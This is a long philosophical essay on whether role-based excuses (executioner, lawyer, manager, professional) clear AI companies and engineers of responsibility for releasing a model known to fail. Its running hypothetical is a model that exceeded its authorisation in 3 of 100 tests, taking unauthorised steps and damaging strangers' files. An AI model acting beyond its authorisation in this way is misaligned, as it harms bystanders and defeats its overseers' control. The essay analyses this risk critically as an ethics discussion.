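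Part of the argument is weaker for releasing an AI system than for doing research. It took a physicist to ask whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but an outsider with the test results can see that a system failed three times in a hundred and form a view about those failures. Outsiders could therefore take over more of the release decision than of the research decisions Douglas discusses, though the duty remains with the company until they do.

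### The executioner of Paris

Louis XVI appointed Charles-Henri Sanson executioner of Paris. Sanson kept his post through the Revolution and executed the king, then the leaders of one defeated faction after another, including men who had given him his orders. In *Professional Detachment* (1995), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum makes the best defence of Sanson he can, in the form of a debate between Sanson and the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier.

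MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26* course notes outline the debate. Mercier accuses Sanson, an executioner, of killing for pay. Sanson answers that lawyers, doctors and soldiers are also paid, and that a tribunal has already passed sentence. He argues that an executioner who acted on his own opinion of the sentence would replace the rule of law with arbitrary choice. Mercier objects that the law may require executions, but it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. Sanson then denies that he is a mere instrument. He says he serves public order, and would resign if the state became so unstable that carrying out its sentences no longer helped preserve that order. He would execute an innocent man whom a proper court had condemned, because he has judged that the role is worth having and can't reconsider that for each prisoner.

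Sanson also says that any number of vengeful citizens would have killed Robespierre, but only he could execute him. He needs this distinction because he would otherwise have to defend the execution as a killing. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, calls this kind of defence the argument of redescription and finds it in several professions. A lawyer who makes a jury believe something she knows to be false may call it zealous advocacy, and a business may call a broken promise the nonperformance of a contract. Even if these descriptions are accurate, the lawyer has still deceived the jury and the business has still broken its promise. An execution is likewise still a killing, so Sanson was justified in executing a prisoner only if he was justified in killing him.

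In the release case, the head of safety can say that she followed company policy when she approved the release. By approving it, she also helped expose people to a model that exceeded its authorisation in 3 of 100 tests. Her compliance with policy may satisfy the board, but it does not answer the complaint of someone whose files the model has destroyed.

Some professionals attribute the harm they do to their role rather than to themselves. Applbaum tests this defence with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people deceive one another and dump toxic waste near their neighbours' homes, all for their own gain. In Roland, everyone has a trustee to pursue his interests and serves as trustee for somebody else. The same people suffer the same harms as in Badland, but those who inflict them are proud of their loyalty to their clients. Their promises to their clients can't justify what they do, because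 a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force, just as a contract killer's promise to kill doesn't excuse him.

The people who design an institution may be right to allow things that nobody within it should do. A legislature might let AI companies decide when to release their models because it expects a licensing office to be slow or incompetent. That would be a good reason not to have the office, but it would not give a company a reason to release a dangerous model.

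Harmful roles are easier to defend as parts of a system that does good overall. Two lawyers who each argue one side may help a court find the truth, though neither tries to be impartial. Applbaum asks defenders of such systems to explain how the good result arises and to show that the necessary conditions hold. If a company says its job is to build models and someone else's job is to restrain it, its defence depends on someone else being able to restrain it. Douglas attached the same condition to the defence lawyer's exemption.

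Applbaum concludes that institutions and their roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. He allows exceptions, since fairness among people who willingly take part in a practice and benefit from it can permit some sharp conduct, such as bluffing in poker. This might cover some of what AI companies do to their rivals, but it doesn't cover what they do to members of the public who never chose to take part.

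His argument depends on a moral theory that not everyone accepts. He thinks people who harm others must be able to give each person they harm a reason that person would accept if reasonable. He concedes that if morality were only a matter of adding up benefits and burdens, there would be no deep objection to a harmful profession whose benefits equalled its harms. The argument also rules out one defence without showing that anyone has done wrong. Bakers and bus companies expose strangers to small risks too, and if the risk from the release is one that anybody might reasonably impose, the company doesn't need special permission.

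### The excuses developers give

MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines a man called J who, unlike Sanson, does not know what he is doing. J lives in a society with unusually well-defined roles, where people who fail to do what others expect of their role face severe disapproval. He schedules trains and has learned that their cargo is none of his business, and he goes on scheduling them when they carry Jews to extermination camps. According to *The Compartmentalization of Life into Social Roles*, a study of MacIntyre's philosophy, MacIntyre holds that moral agents must take responsibility as rational individuals and not only for their social roles.

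Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, apply the work of Applbaum and MacIntyre to AI developers (individual engineers and data scientists). They argue that developers are central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents, and that nothing justifies this. According to a news summary of the article, Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), they draw three conditions of moral agency from MacIntyre. A developer must see herself as more than her role, belong to a community where she can discuss moral questions, and work somewhere that lets her act on her conclusions. From existing studies, Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers do feel responsible for more than their role, but lack such a community and often such a workplace.

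*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* connects developers' excuses with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. The paper explains that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome, and each official tends to play down the ethical side of their own part. An AI model may have hundreds of contributors, so each can truthfully say they did very little.

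Devdiscourse lists four excuses developers give and a reply to each. Some developers say they are responsible only for the uses they intended, but anyone who foresees misuse must at least try to design against it. Others say they can't predict how customers will use a system, but the people who select and refine the data are best placed to anticipate misuse. A third excuse is that management ordered the work. That pressure is real, but developers often have discretion over a model's parameters or performance thresholds. The last excuse is that bias and unemployment are an unavoidable part of progress, but people should work to reduce harms they can foresee.

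These replies are most convincing when the developer controls the decision at issue. An engineer who chooses the point at which a model must stop and ask for permission can't blame management for that choice. But the engineer in the release case doesn't decide whether to release the model, and she may not know what the ministry wants it for. *Mele's Digital Zygote* raises the further problem that the argument for calling developers negligent depends on foreseeability, and the behaviour of neural networks may not be foreseeable. This does little to help the company, though, because it has good evidence that there will be another failure, even if it can't predict what that failure will be.

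In an interview for Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Tricia Griffin says that the companies that deploy AI systems, or their chief executives, should bear legal responsibility, but individual developers should still have to account for their choices. She gives the example of the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Somebody set its parameters, but she says the public discussion never included the developers.

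The reforms that Devdiscourse reports are meant to change the conditions in which developers work. Universities should teach developers about the social context of what they build, and professional associations should make ethical reflection part of technical papers and talks. Employers should be open about what a system is for, give developers access to experts in the relevant field, and review ethical questions throughout development. With these reforms, the engineer would probably know the ministry's plans and have colleagues to discuss them with, but the chief executive could still release the model after hearing her concerns.

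### If we don't, someone else will

The company might accept all this but say that holding back would change nothing, because its rival would release a similar model. This is the replaceability argument, that an act is excusable because someone else would have done the same thing. Applbaum distinguishes two claims that people tend to confuse. In his example, a campaign strategist who slanders an opponent may say that someone else would do it if she didn't, or that someone else would do it even more viciously. He thinks the first claim may be true but justifies little, while the second would justify a great deal if it were true, but is false.

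A calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose the total harm is 100 units if the company releases its model, whatever the rival does. If the company abstains, there is a 0.8 probability that the rival releases a model that causes 90 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.8 × 90 = 72 units, so abstaining reduces expected harm by 28 units, even though the rival will probably release its model.

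If the rival is more careless and its model would cause 120 units of harm, the expected harm from abstaining rises to 0.8 × 120 = 96, so abstaining prevents only 4. If the rival is also certain to release, the harm is 120, so abstaining adds 20. Abstaining increases expected harm whenever the rival's probability of release times the harm its model would cause exceeds 100. For a model that would cause 120 units, this happens when the probability is above about 0.83.

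So it is not enough for the company to say that someone else would do it. It needs good estimates of what the rival will do and how much harm will follow, and it has a commercial motive to exaggerate both. Small errors matter because, if the rival would cause 120 units of harm, raising the probability that it acts from 0.8 to 0.9 turns a benefit of 4 units from holding back into a loss of 8. Companies whose safety policies refer to competitors face the same difficulty.

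The calculation also assumes that a second release adds no harm, perhaps because the two models compete for the same users. If the harms add up, the rival's expected 72 units of harm in the first example will occur whatever the company does, and abstaining prevents the full 100. The rival may also be hurrying only to keep up. If it would release with a probability of 0.5 once the company held back, the expected harm after abstaining falls from 72 to 45, so abstaining prevents 55.

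The engineer could make the same argument about herself, since a colleague might take over her work on the launch within a week. Her refusal may prevent almost nothing if the colleague is just as competent, and it could make the release more dangerous if he is less careful.

None of this affects duties that don't depend on outcomes. Suppose the company falsely tells the ministry that the model passed every test. The lie is just as dishonest if the rival would have told it too, and the ministry can still complain to the company. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job, so judging by results alone favours accepting. Williams thought this missed the special responsibility that people have for what they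 do themselves, as opposed to what others do.

The duty not to harm people recklessly is a mixed case, because whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on the alternatives. If the rival is certain to release a model that would do more harm to the same people, those people might prefer that the company release its model first. Applbaum accepts that violating a rule can sometimes be permissible if the rule is self-defeating or following it would leave some people worse off and nobody better off. But the two models may harm different people. Someone injured by the company's model who would not have been injured by the rival's has little reason to accept a total that is 20 units lower as a justification.

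### Private conscience and moral disagreement

Political realists also object that private conscience is unaccountable. Nobody chose the engineer to decide which risks the public should run. People disagree about morality, and a colleague with different principles might be just as sure that the ministry should have the model. If everyone in the company acted on conscience, the outcome would depend on who happened to be in a position to prevail.

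In his debate with Mercier, Sanson says that if he acted on his personal judgement in each case, he would stop being an executioner and become a serial killer. Mercier replies that he is asking Sanson only to refuse some of the executions his office requires, not to kill anyone else. Sanson answers that if he refused to execute some prisoners, he would be killing the rest because he personally condemned them, which would make him a hired assassin. But he would still kill only people whom a court had condemned, and refusing to do harm on grounds of conscience is much less dangerous than doing harm on those grounds. An engineer who declines to work on a launch decides only for herself, and the company can replace her. A head of safety may be able to stop the release altogether, so she owes other people an explanation if she does.

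The realists' objection applies more strongly to developers who act on their conscience in secret. In the Maastricht University interview, Griffin describes developers who respond to unethical requests by deliberately doing a bad job or claiming that the request isn't technically feasible. An engineer who openly states her objection and her evidence lets other people show her if she is wrong, which they can't do when she hides her reasons. Applbaum takes a related view of government officials, rejecting both the obedient servant and the official who does whatever he can get away with. In his view, officials who dissent should consider what harm or injustice is at issue, and whether those giving the orders have legitimate authority and legitimate reasons.

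Moral disagreement is a more serious difficulty. People who disagree about taxation or equality can usually agree that nobody should carelessly burn down a neighbour's barn, so the duty not to harm others recklessly is less controversial than most political principles. But people who accept this duty may still disagree about whether 3 failures in 100 are too many. One common test is what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. Douglas thinks this test may be easier to apply to scientists than to ordinary citizens, because scientists belong to close communities that routinely discuss the implications of their work. AI developers may not have such a community. Griffin says in the Maastricht University interview that when they present their models at conferences, the scrutiny is all technical.

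Following company policy doesn't avoid the disagreement either, because the people who wrote the policy had their own views about acceptable risk, and the public had no more say in those views than in the engineer's. The realists' objection would be stronger if a legislature had debated and set a limit on failures, and the engineer wanted the company to follow her own limit instead. She would then have a moral reason to respect the law, since people who disagree about risk need a fair way to decide what to allow. But a law that permitted the release would not require her to work on it, just as the law that Sanson served did not require anyone to become an executioner.

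## The view that moral reasons justify roles and roles then guide conduct

Most people think a judge should sentence a robber according to the law, without first working out whether society would gain from jailing him. They also think there must be good reasons for having courts and prisons. The justified-role view extends these two beliefs to roles in general. It holds that a role must first be morally justified, and that its holder can then normally follow it without reopening the moral question.

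### Practices and the acts that fall under them

John Rawls gave the best-known account of the two steps in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). In his example, a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father says it is to protect good people from bad ones. The first answer suits a judge, who considers what the defendant did, and the second suits a legislator, who considers what a system of punishment will do for society.

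Rawls wanted to defend utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Critics said that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if this would stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls replied that they had not said who would decide this, or by what authority. He imagined an institution called "telishment" that would let senior judges frame an innocent person during a crime wave if they thought it would benefit society. Nobody could effectively check these judges, and people would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. So a utilitarian legislator would have little reason to set up telishment, even if framing one person would do some good.

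The same method is useful in the release case. Suppose the chief executive defends the release by saying that the rival is six weeks behind and more careless. That may be a good argument about one model, but as a general rule it would allow any company to release a model with known faults whenever its executives believed a worse competitor was close. The rival's executives could use the same rule, and outsiders could rarely check what either company believed. A legislator would be unlikely to adopt this rule, though she might adopt a narrower one that required an independent retest first.

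Rawls made a similar argument about promises. People who make promises give up the freedom to do whatever seems best when the time comes, so that others can plan. Someone who breaks a promise may plead that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, but not merely that breaking it was best on the whole.

He thought critics had missed this because they saw all rules as summaries of past decisions. A doctor who has often found it best not to tell dying patients the truth might make that a rule, but could drop it for an unusual patient. The rules of a practice are different because they define the activity. Stealing a base, unlike throwing a ball or running, is possible only under the rules of baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood the game.

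Rawls's account of practices is of limited use to AI developers, because a company can send a model to a ministry whether or not there is any established practice of release. Similarly, a person can throw a ball without the game of baseball, but can steal a base only within it. Rawls himself thought that practices define relatively few actions in moral life and that his account was more useful for legal arguments.

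A company's release policy could be a rule of either kind. If a limit of 5 failures in 100 is the staff's best guess from earlier models, it is a summary, and an engineer who thinks the new model is different should question it. If the company has announced the limit so that customers and regulators can rely on it, raising it for one launch is more like breaking a promise. But the company has only promised the public that it won't release anything worse, so an engineer who wants to hold back a model with 3 failures isn't asking it to break that promise.

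Rawls denied that his view was conservative. People can be as radical as they like about a practice, but they are then acting as reformers rather than as players or officials.

### Leaving the moral question closed

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the term "exclusionary reason" for the kind of reason that keeps a moral question closed. Michael Moore defines it as a reason not to act for certain reasons. For example, a soldier ordered to take the coast road has a reason not to act on his own opinion that the other road is quicker. His opinion may be correct, but the army would lose much of the benefit of having a commander if every soldier acted on such opinions.

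It is less clear how much a role excludes. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, distinguishes three models. On the balancing model, a role adds reasons that its holder weighs against others. On the shielding model, a role has its own moral code and excludes every reason from outside it. On the filtering model, which Russell prefers, a role excludes some reasons and lets others through. Suppose the engineer dislikes the ministry's foreign policy and also thinks the model is unsafe. On the balancing model, she would weigh both concerns. On the shielding model, she would exclude both, though safety would count if the role's own code included it. On the filtering model, her role might exclude her views on foreign policy but not her evidence about safety.

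Filtering fits the justified-role view best, because the moral case for having a role can also show what its holder should ignore. A company may have good reasons not to let each engineer choose its customers, but it has much less reason to want engineers to ignore dangers they are among the first to notice.

Thomas Nagel's essay "Ruthlessness in Public Life" (1978) explains why public roles might legitimately permit things that private life does not. Morality covers both what happens and what each person does to others. Public institutions serve many people and have no families or friends of their own, so Nagel thought that officials should give more weight to results and be more strictly impartial. For example, a state may tax the rich to help the poor, but a private citizen may not take a neighbour's money to do so. Nagel thought that public morality came from the same source as private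 morality, not from private morality itself, so an official's special permissions are part of ethics rather than an exemption from it.

An AI company can use only part of this argument. It may say, like a government, that it has to consider the overall results of releasing a model. But Nagel's officials also have to be impartial, and a company is free to favour its shareholders. If it imposes a risk on the public for the public's long-run good and keeps the profits, it is claiming an official's permission to impose that risk without accepting the duty to be impartial.

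Nagel also worried that people in office feel too little responsibility for what they do. He accepted that anyone who takes a public post may have to act against some of his own principles, and that sometimes he should. But an official must refuse when his superiors want his help with a judicial murder or a war of aggression, because public morality itself forbids both.

### A defence lawyer's excuse

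In 1973 Robert Garrow told his lawyers in New York State, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, where he had left the bodies of two young women he had killed. The lawyers found the bodies and told nobody for months, even when the father of one of the women came to ask for help. This would have been a terrible thing for almost anyone else to do. The lawyers said they owed their client confidentiality.

In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the philosopher of law David Luban set out what such an excuse needs. The lawyer must show that a duty of his role requires the act, that the role could not work without that duty, that the institution needs the role, and that the institution does enough moral good to be worth having. In the Garrow case, the act was keeping silent, the duty was confidentiality, the role was defence lawyer, and the institution was the adversarial criminal trial, in which each side argues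 its own case. The trial does good partly by protecting people from the power of the state. If lawyers passed on their clients' confessions, defendants could not safely talk to them, and the right not to incriminate oneself would be worth little to anyone who needed legal advice.

A flaw at any stage weakens the excuse. A lawyer who burned the victim's diary could not cite confidentiality, because that duty doesn't require him to destroy evidence. If he humiliated a truthful witness, he would have to show that a defence lawyer's role includes a duty to do so. A critic could also question the need for such partisan lawyers by pointing to Germany, where judges do much more of the questioning. Finally, the institution may not be working as intended. If defence lawyers have so many clients that they rarely investigate anything, the trial does little to test the prosecution's case.

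Luban thought the adversary system as a whole had only a modest justification. It probably works no worse than the alternatives, and replacing it would be disruptive. That justifies keeping the system but doesn't excuse everything lawyers do in it. Lawyers have the strongest excuse in criminal defence, where an individual faces the state, and a much weaker one when they help a large company conceal a dangerous product. When the excuse fails, they have to answer to ordinary morality. Luban calls this view moral activism.

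In the release case, the head of safety's chain of justification is weakest between her duty and her role. Her duty was to apply the policy, but her role exists to keep dangerous models from leaving the company, and applying a lax policy does not serve that purpose.

### What managers owe to outsiders

The chief executive has a different role. In a well-known 1970 essay in *The New York Times Magazine*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should usually make as much money for them as possible, within the law and ethical custom and without deception or fraud. In his view, an executive who spends the owners' money on a public cause is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected officials.

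Friedman gives a moral argument for a role that leaves out most moral questions. The argument depends on somebody else making adequate rules. In the release case, there may be no law about models that exceed their authorisation, and little custom, so Friedman's executive would have few limits to observe. His comparison with taxation also weakens his argument here, because an executive who releases a risky model imposes risks on people who never elected him and don't even own shares.

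The philosopher Joseph Heath keeps the competitive role but derives stricter duties from the purpose of markets. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he starts from an economic theorem. If markets are competitive, everyone has the relevant information and nobody can shift costs onto outsiders, trading leads to a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This is why society lets companies seek profit even though competition is often unpleasant for the losers. But seeking profit leads to efficiency only if those conditions roughly hold. A company that makes money by polluting a river, or by selling to customers who don't know about a defect, is exploiting a market failure. Heath thinks managers have a duty not to do this even where the law allows it.

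Heath's view and Friedman's can lead to different decisions. Suppose releasing the model now, rather than after two more months of work, earns the company an extra $40 million, and the gains and losses of customers and rivals cancel out. Releasing now also causes an expected $60 million of damage to outsiders, who won't be able to recover their losses. If law and custom permit the release, Friedman's manager goes ahead. Heath's manager should wait, because the company makes its $40 million only by imposing a larger loss on other people.

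If the expected damage were $10 million, the company could pay for it and still have $30 million left, so the release would no longer depend on shifting costs to others. But the people harmed would still be worse off unless the company paid them. Even full payment might not satisfy someone who had lost something irreplaceable, and an efficiency calculation doesn't account for that complaint.

In the sale to the ministry, Friedman's ban on deception forbids the company to lie about the three failures, but may let it stay silent if the ministry doesn't ask. On Heath's approach, the manager should disclose the failures, because the company would otherwise profit from the ministry's ignorance.

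Heath recognises a difficulty with his approach. Economists have shown that when one condition for efficiency fails, meeting the others may not make things better. If the company holds back and a careless rival takes its customers, total damage could rise, as in the replaceability argument. A duty that improves a market when every company follows it may therefore do little good when only one does. This supports a rule that binds both companies, and Heath thinks firms should not lobby against rules that correct market failures.

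### Two standards of care in law

Courts also have to decide whether to judge people by a general standard or by the standards of their role. In ordinary negligence cases, the jury considers whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have. The custom of a trade is evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. The owners pointed out that few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

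American courts usually treat doctors and lawyers differently from other defendants. In *AI Malpractice*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) explains that a jury in a malpractice case may consider only whether the professional departed from customary practice, not whether the custom was reasonable. A method can count as customary even if only a minority of practitioners accept it. Claimants usually need expert witnesses to establish the custom, and in many states they also need a member of the profession to certify that the claim has merit. However, professionals cannot use a contract to escape liability for malpractice.

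This professional standard can be stricter or laxer than what a jury would demand. Choi also rejects the idea that the standard rewards professions for being prestigious or trustworthy, since courts first applied it when medicine and law had little prestige and were full of infighting. It exists to protect people whose work often turns out badly even when they do it well, because juries would find it easy to blame a doctor whose patient died or a lawyer whose client lost.

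The reasoning has the same two steps as the justified-role view. Society has a reason to let some occupations set their own standards, and courts then judge members by those standards. Choi thinks this reason applies only if the work requires judgement that science can't replace, bad outcomes are unavoidable, and the service is vital to society. Courts have stopped letting some occupations, including architects and engineers, set their own standards.

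Choi applies these conditions to AI modelers, meaning the people who build and train models. He believes their work meets the condition about bad outcomes, because even competent modelers produce systems that cause harm. It is less clear that the work requires judgement. Modelers choose a network's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, but much of the rest is routine. Testing is also more orderly than for conventional software, which can fail at any point in its code. Modelers hold back part of their data, typically 20 to 50 per cent, and measure how well the trained model does on it. Choi therefore thinks experts may come to agree on standards that a jury could apply.

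Choi thought in 2024 that AI failed the remaining condition, because society could still manage without it. Prominent people in the field were calling for a slowdown, and he questioned whether courts should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its leaders thought it couldn't. He compared AI with early aviation, which American lawyers classed as ultrahazardous. Aircraft operators were strictly liable, meaning they had to pay for the harm they caused however careful they had been. Choi recommends strict liability for AI in the near term, and a reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell agrees. Choi thinks courts could later use the professional standard where experts still rely on judgement, and ordinary negligence where they have agreed on basic precautions.

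Choi's claim about testing is less convincing for a model like the one in the release case. A failure rate on held-back data is informative if the data resemble the model's later use. The ministry's tasks may be nothing like the company's 100 tests, and someone has to decide which unexpected steps count as exceeding authorisation. Choi acknowledges that generated outputs are harder to test and that systems often do worse in use than in testing. His claim that AI is not essential is also likely to weaken as more people come to depend on it.

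The choice of standard could decide a lawsuit. Suppose the model damages a stranger's files, and every company in the industry releases models that fail in 3 of 100 tests. Under the professional standard, the company has a good defence. Under ordinary negligence, a jury can find that the whole industry is careless, as Hand did with the tugs. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless.

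The professional standard also needs a profession with customs worth following, and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt has argued that AI development lacks much of what makes medicine a profession. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) would make AI engineering a profession. She believes that a new standard of care would not do much unless engineers also had institutions for governing themselves and changed their culture. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (September 2024), Choi complains that policymakers have concentrated on AI systems and neglected the workers who design, test and maintain them. But the engineer in the release case did her testing properly and doesn't decide on the release, so a standard of care for engineers would probably clear her without settling whether the company was careless.

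### Stepping outside the role

Daniel Bibb, a Manhattan prosecutor, spent two years reinvestigating a murder and came to believe that the two men convicted of it were innocent. His superiors told him to defend the convictions in court. He took the assignment and later told a newspaper that he had done his best to lose.

Luban defended Bibb, but Simon (2015) reports an objection from another legal ethicist, W. Bradley Wendel. Wendel argued that Bibb's superiors had the public responsibility for the decision and had presumably considered the same evidence, and that Bibb showed disrespect for the legal system by substituting his own view. In his own work, Wendel draws on Rawls's idea that the rules of a practice can prevent people from weighing every case on its merits. Simon agrees that institutional structure matters and that lawyers are not routinely free to act on their own conclusions.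 Baderin makes the related point that a doctor who believes a patient's life support should end must still take account of relatives and colleagues who disagree.

Wendel's objection depends on Bibb's superiors having examined the evidence carefully, but Wendel says only that they "presumably" did. If they did, Bibb had a reason to defer to them, but he had much less reason if they wanted to avoid embarrassment. The engineer has a weaker reason to defer than Bibb did, because nobody gave her chief executive public responsibility for deciding what risks strangers should run. Still, Bibb could have refused the case openly, and losing it on purpose faces the same objection as a developer's deliberately bad work.

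Judges face a harder version of the problem. If they have what Reeves calls an obligation of fidelity to the law, they can normally ignore moral considerations that are not part of the law. Reeves argues that they have no such general obligation where applying the law threatens a serious moral wrong. Most people would make some exception, since few admire the judges who returned escaped slaves to their owners, but deciding where the exception begins is much harder. If a judge has to consider in every case whether the wrong is serious enough, she again faces the moral question that her role was meant to settle.

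Rawls suggests a way to reduce this problem. He treats an exception as a further specification of a rule rather than a departure from it, so the people who design a role can write exceptions into it. The company might let any engineer delay a launch for a week if she finds a failure that the people who wrote the policy didn't consider. She would then need to judge only whether they had considered the failure, not whether release is right all things considered. But no list of exceptions will cover every case, and the worst cases may be ones nobody foresaw.

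### Whether a justified institution binds its members

A person may have no duty to an institution, even a good one. In "Role Obligations", Hardimon holds that a role's function determines its duties, and that their moral force comes from the role itself. He rejects the view that people have such duties only if they signed up for them, since people are born into roles such as sister and citizen. But he thinks a role is binding only if people could accept it on reflection, so a slave has no moral duty to be a good slave.

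In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (2000), A. John Simmons defends a version of the view that Hardimon attacked. He thinks an institution's rules bind someone only if a moral principle from outside the institution connects her to it. The clearest example is when she has promised to follow the rules. In an earlier book, *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he imagined an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers that demands dues from philosophers who never joined. They may ignore the demand, even if the institute is just and useful. If Simmons is right, the two steps of the justified-role view, showing that an institution is good and that it assigns someone a duty, do not establish that she morally ought to perform that duty.

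Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, gives examples that make Simmons's view harder to accept. Adult children can owe their parents care that they never agreed to provide, and a commanding officer owes her soldiers more protection than she owes strangers. But Moreau doesn't think every role duty is a moral one. Soldiers' duty to wear their uniform, for instance, seems to be only a rule of the job. A role duty is moral only if performing it and binding someone to it are both compatible with respect for the equal value of everyone's life.

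Simmons's objection doesn't release the engineer from the duties of her job, because she accepted the job. But as Applbaum argued, her promise to her employer can't justify wronging anyone else. The objection matters more for the company. Legislators might have excellent reasons to create a role in which AI companies protect the public from dangerous models, but a company could reply that it never accepted that role. It could not use that reply to escape the duty not to harm people recklessly.

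## Whether AI developers have a settled role

The functional view and the justified-role view both depend on being able to say what an AI developer's role is. Engineers, investors and ministers give different answers, and asking more people is unlikely to settle the question. Burelli's theory of functions offers a way around this disagreement by treating a function as a fact about history. If AI companies have lasted because they produce a particular effect, then producing that effect is their function, whatever people think they are for.

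### Burelli's test applied to an AI company

Burelli and Camboni (2023), in *The function of solidarity and its normative implications*, use Max Weber's account of capitalism to distinguish how an institution began from why it lasted. On that account, capitalism arose by chance as a by-product of Protestant ethics, but it persisted and spread because it was efficient. In the same way, OpenAI's function depends on what has kept it and companies like it going, not on its beginnings in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory.

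A company's declared purpose doesn't determine its function either. Burelli and Camboni use the sociologist Robert Merton's example of the Hopi, who danced to bring rain, although the function of the dance was to strengthen group solidarity. An AI company's announcement that it works for the benefit of humanity may be similar if its main effect is to attract researchers who would otherwise work elsewhere. The founders could still sincerely believe in the declared purpose, as the dancers did.

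One candidate for the function is attracting capital, since training large models is so expensive that many AI companies have survived for years on investors' money. But this standard is not much use for judging conduct. It implies that a good AI company is one that investors keep funding, and that the company in the release case should go ahead if the launch would impress investors more than the three failures would alarm them. The blood-testing company Theranos met the same standard for most of its roughly fifteen years, raising more than $700 million for a machine that did not work.

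AI companies may instead persist because they do useful work for customers. The three failures would then count against the model to the extent that customers minded them, but a stranger whose files the model altered is not a customer, so that person's objections would not count in themselves. Or AI companies may persist because they produce increasingly capable models, which attract investors and customers. The company might then do well without releasing this model, provided it could pay for the next one.

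Choosing between these candidates is hard because there have been few AI companies and most are young. Inflection AI had raised more than a billion dollars and trained a competitive model before Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Inflection may have had too few paying customers, which would suggest that funding and a competitive model are not enough, or Microsoft may have made Inflection's staff a better offer.

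A defender of the theory could reply that AI companies have all three functions. Burelli and Prinz allow for this. Armies, for example, have protected states against invaders and rulers against their own subjects, and both effects helped armies to last. But the theory doesn't rank these functions, so an officer who wants to be a good soldier can't use it to decide what to do when a crowd gathers outside the palace. The chief executive of an AI company has the same problem if an early release would please investors but deter careful customers.

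Preventing harm to outsiders is not one of the three candidate functions, though it could become a function. An airline whose planes crash loses its passengers and eventually its licence, so airlines probably persist in part because they carry people safely. If courts and regulators closed AI companies that harmed outsiders, avoiding such harm would help to explain which companies survived. On Burelli's theory, however, a function depends on what has already helped a thing survive, as the example of the polar bear's glands showed. If a legislature passed a strict safety law tomorrow, AI companies would have no safety function until some of them had survived because they were safe, so the theory would not help in judging a release next week.

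### Whether the company's function takes priority

Even if historians found a single function for AI companies, it would still be unclear why it should take priority over other moral considerations. Burelli gives politics that priority because a group's survival depends on it. Burelli and Prinz illustrate this with a group under attack that has no way to make binding decisions. Some members want to flee and others want to fight, and either choice leads to more disagreements, such as where to go or who should stand in the front line. A group that can't settle these questions splinters and probably perishes.

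The same exercise gives a different result for AI companies. A country with none would have to buy models from abroad or go without them, as every country did until recently. It might be poorer, but it could still make and enforce decisions.

Burelli and Prinz also argue that people can't give up one mechanism for meeting a need until another is available. In the release case, the rival's model will be available in six weeks. The chief executive can argue that the rival will release a similar model anyway, but that undermines the argument that society can't manage without the company's model.

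National defence is the best case for giving an AI company's function priority. Burelli and Camboni mention Japanese feudal lords who rejected firearms as dishonourable and ruled only briefly compared with lords who adopted them. If AI is like gunpowder, a state that lacks it may not survive, and the ministry's request becomes urgent. But this argument gives priority to the state's function, so the people who answer for the state should judge whether it needs this model. The argument also doesn't support releasing the model to the public. And an army may fight worse with software that alters files without permission.

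Burelli and Camboni add that functions are unavoidable only as long as one cares whether the system persists. Nearly everyone has reason to care whether their state persists. Investors and employees care whether an AI company survives, but a customer who can buy from a rival may not, and someone harmed by its model may prefer that it close.

### Six roles a developer might hold

People who argue about AI developers usually borrow a role from an older occupation. The table compares six such roles. Some apply to companies and some to individuals, so a company and its engineer could hold different roles.

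| Role | Function | Standard | Verdict on the release case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (company) | Supply products that work | No defects that a feasible change would remove, and clear warnings about remaining dangers | Fix the fault if possible; otherwise warn buyers and restrict the model's uses |
| Professional engineer (individual) | Apply technical skill without endangering the public | Approve only work she believes to be safe, and report dangers | Refuse to approve the model and report all three failures |
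| Scientist (individual or company) | Find things out and let others check them | Honest results that others can test | Publish the test results; no verdict on releasing the model |
| State supplier (company) | Equip the government for its tasks | Deliver what the law and the contract require, and disclose known faults | Supply the ministry if it accepts the failures; no verdict on public release |
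| Holder of quasi-public power (company) | Make decisions that affect people who have no say in them | Impartiality, public reasons and outside review | Wait until an independent body has reviewed the release |
| Trustee of a stated mission (company) | Carry out the purpose for which it holds its resources | Put the mission before profit | Depends on the mission, but profit alone can't justify release |

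The manufacturer's role is becoming more settled in law. In 2024 the European Union revised its rules on defective products to cover software, including AI, and gave member states until December 2026 to apply them. The revised rules will help determine who pays when a model causes harm, but they don't set a failure rate at which a model counts as defective.

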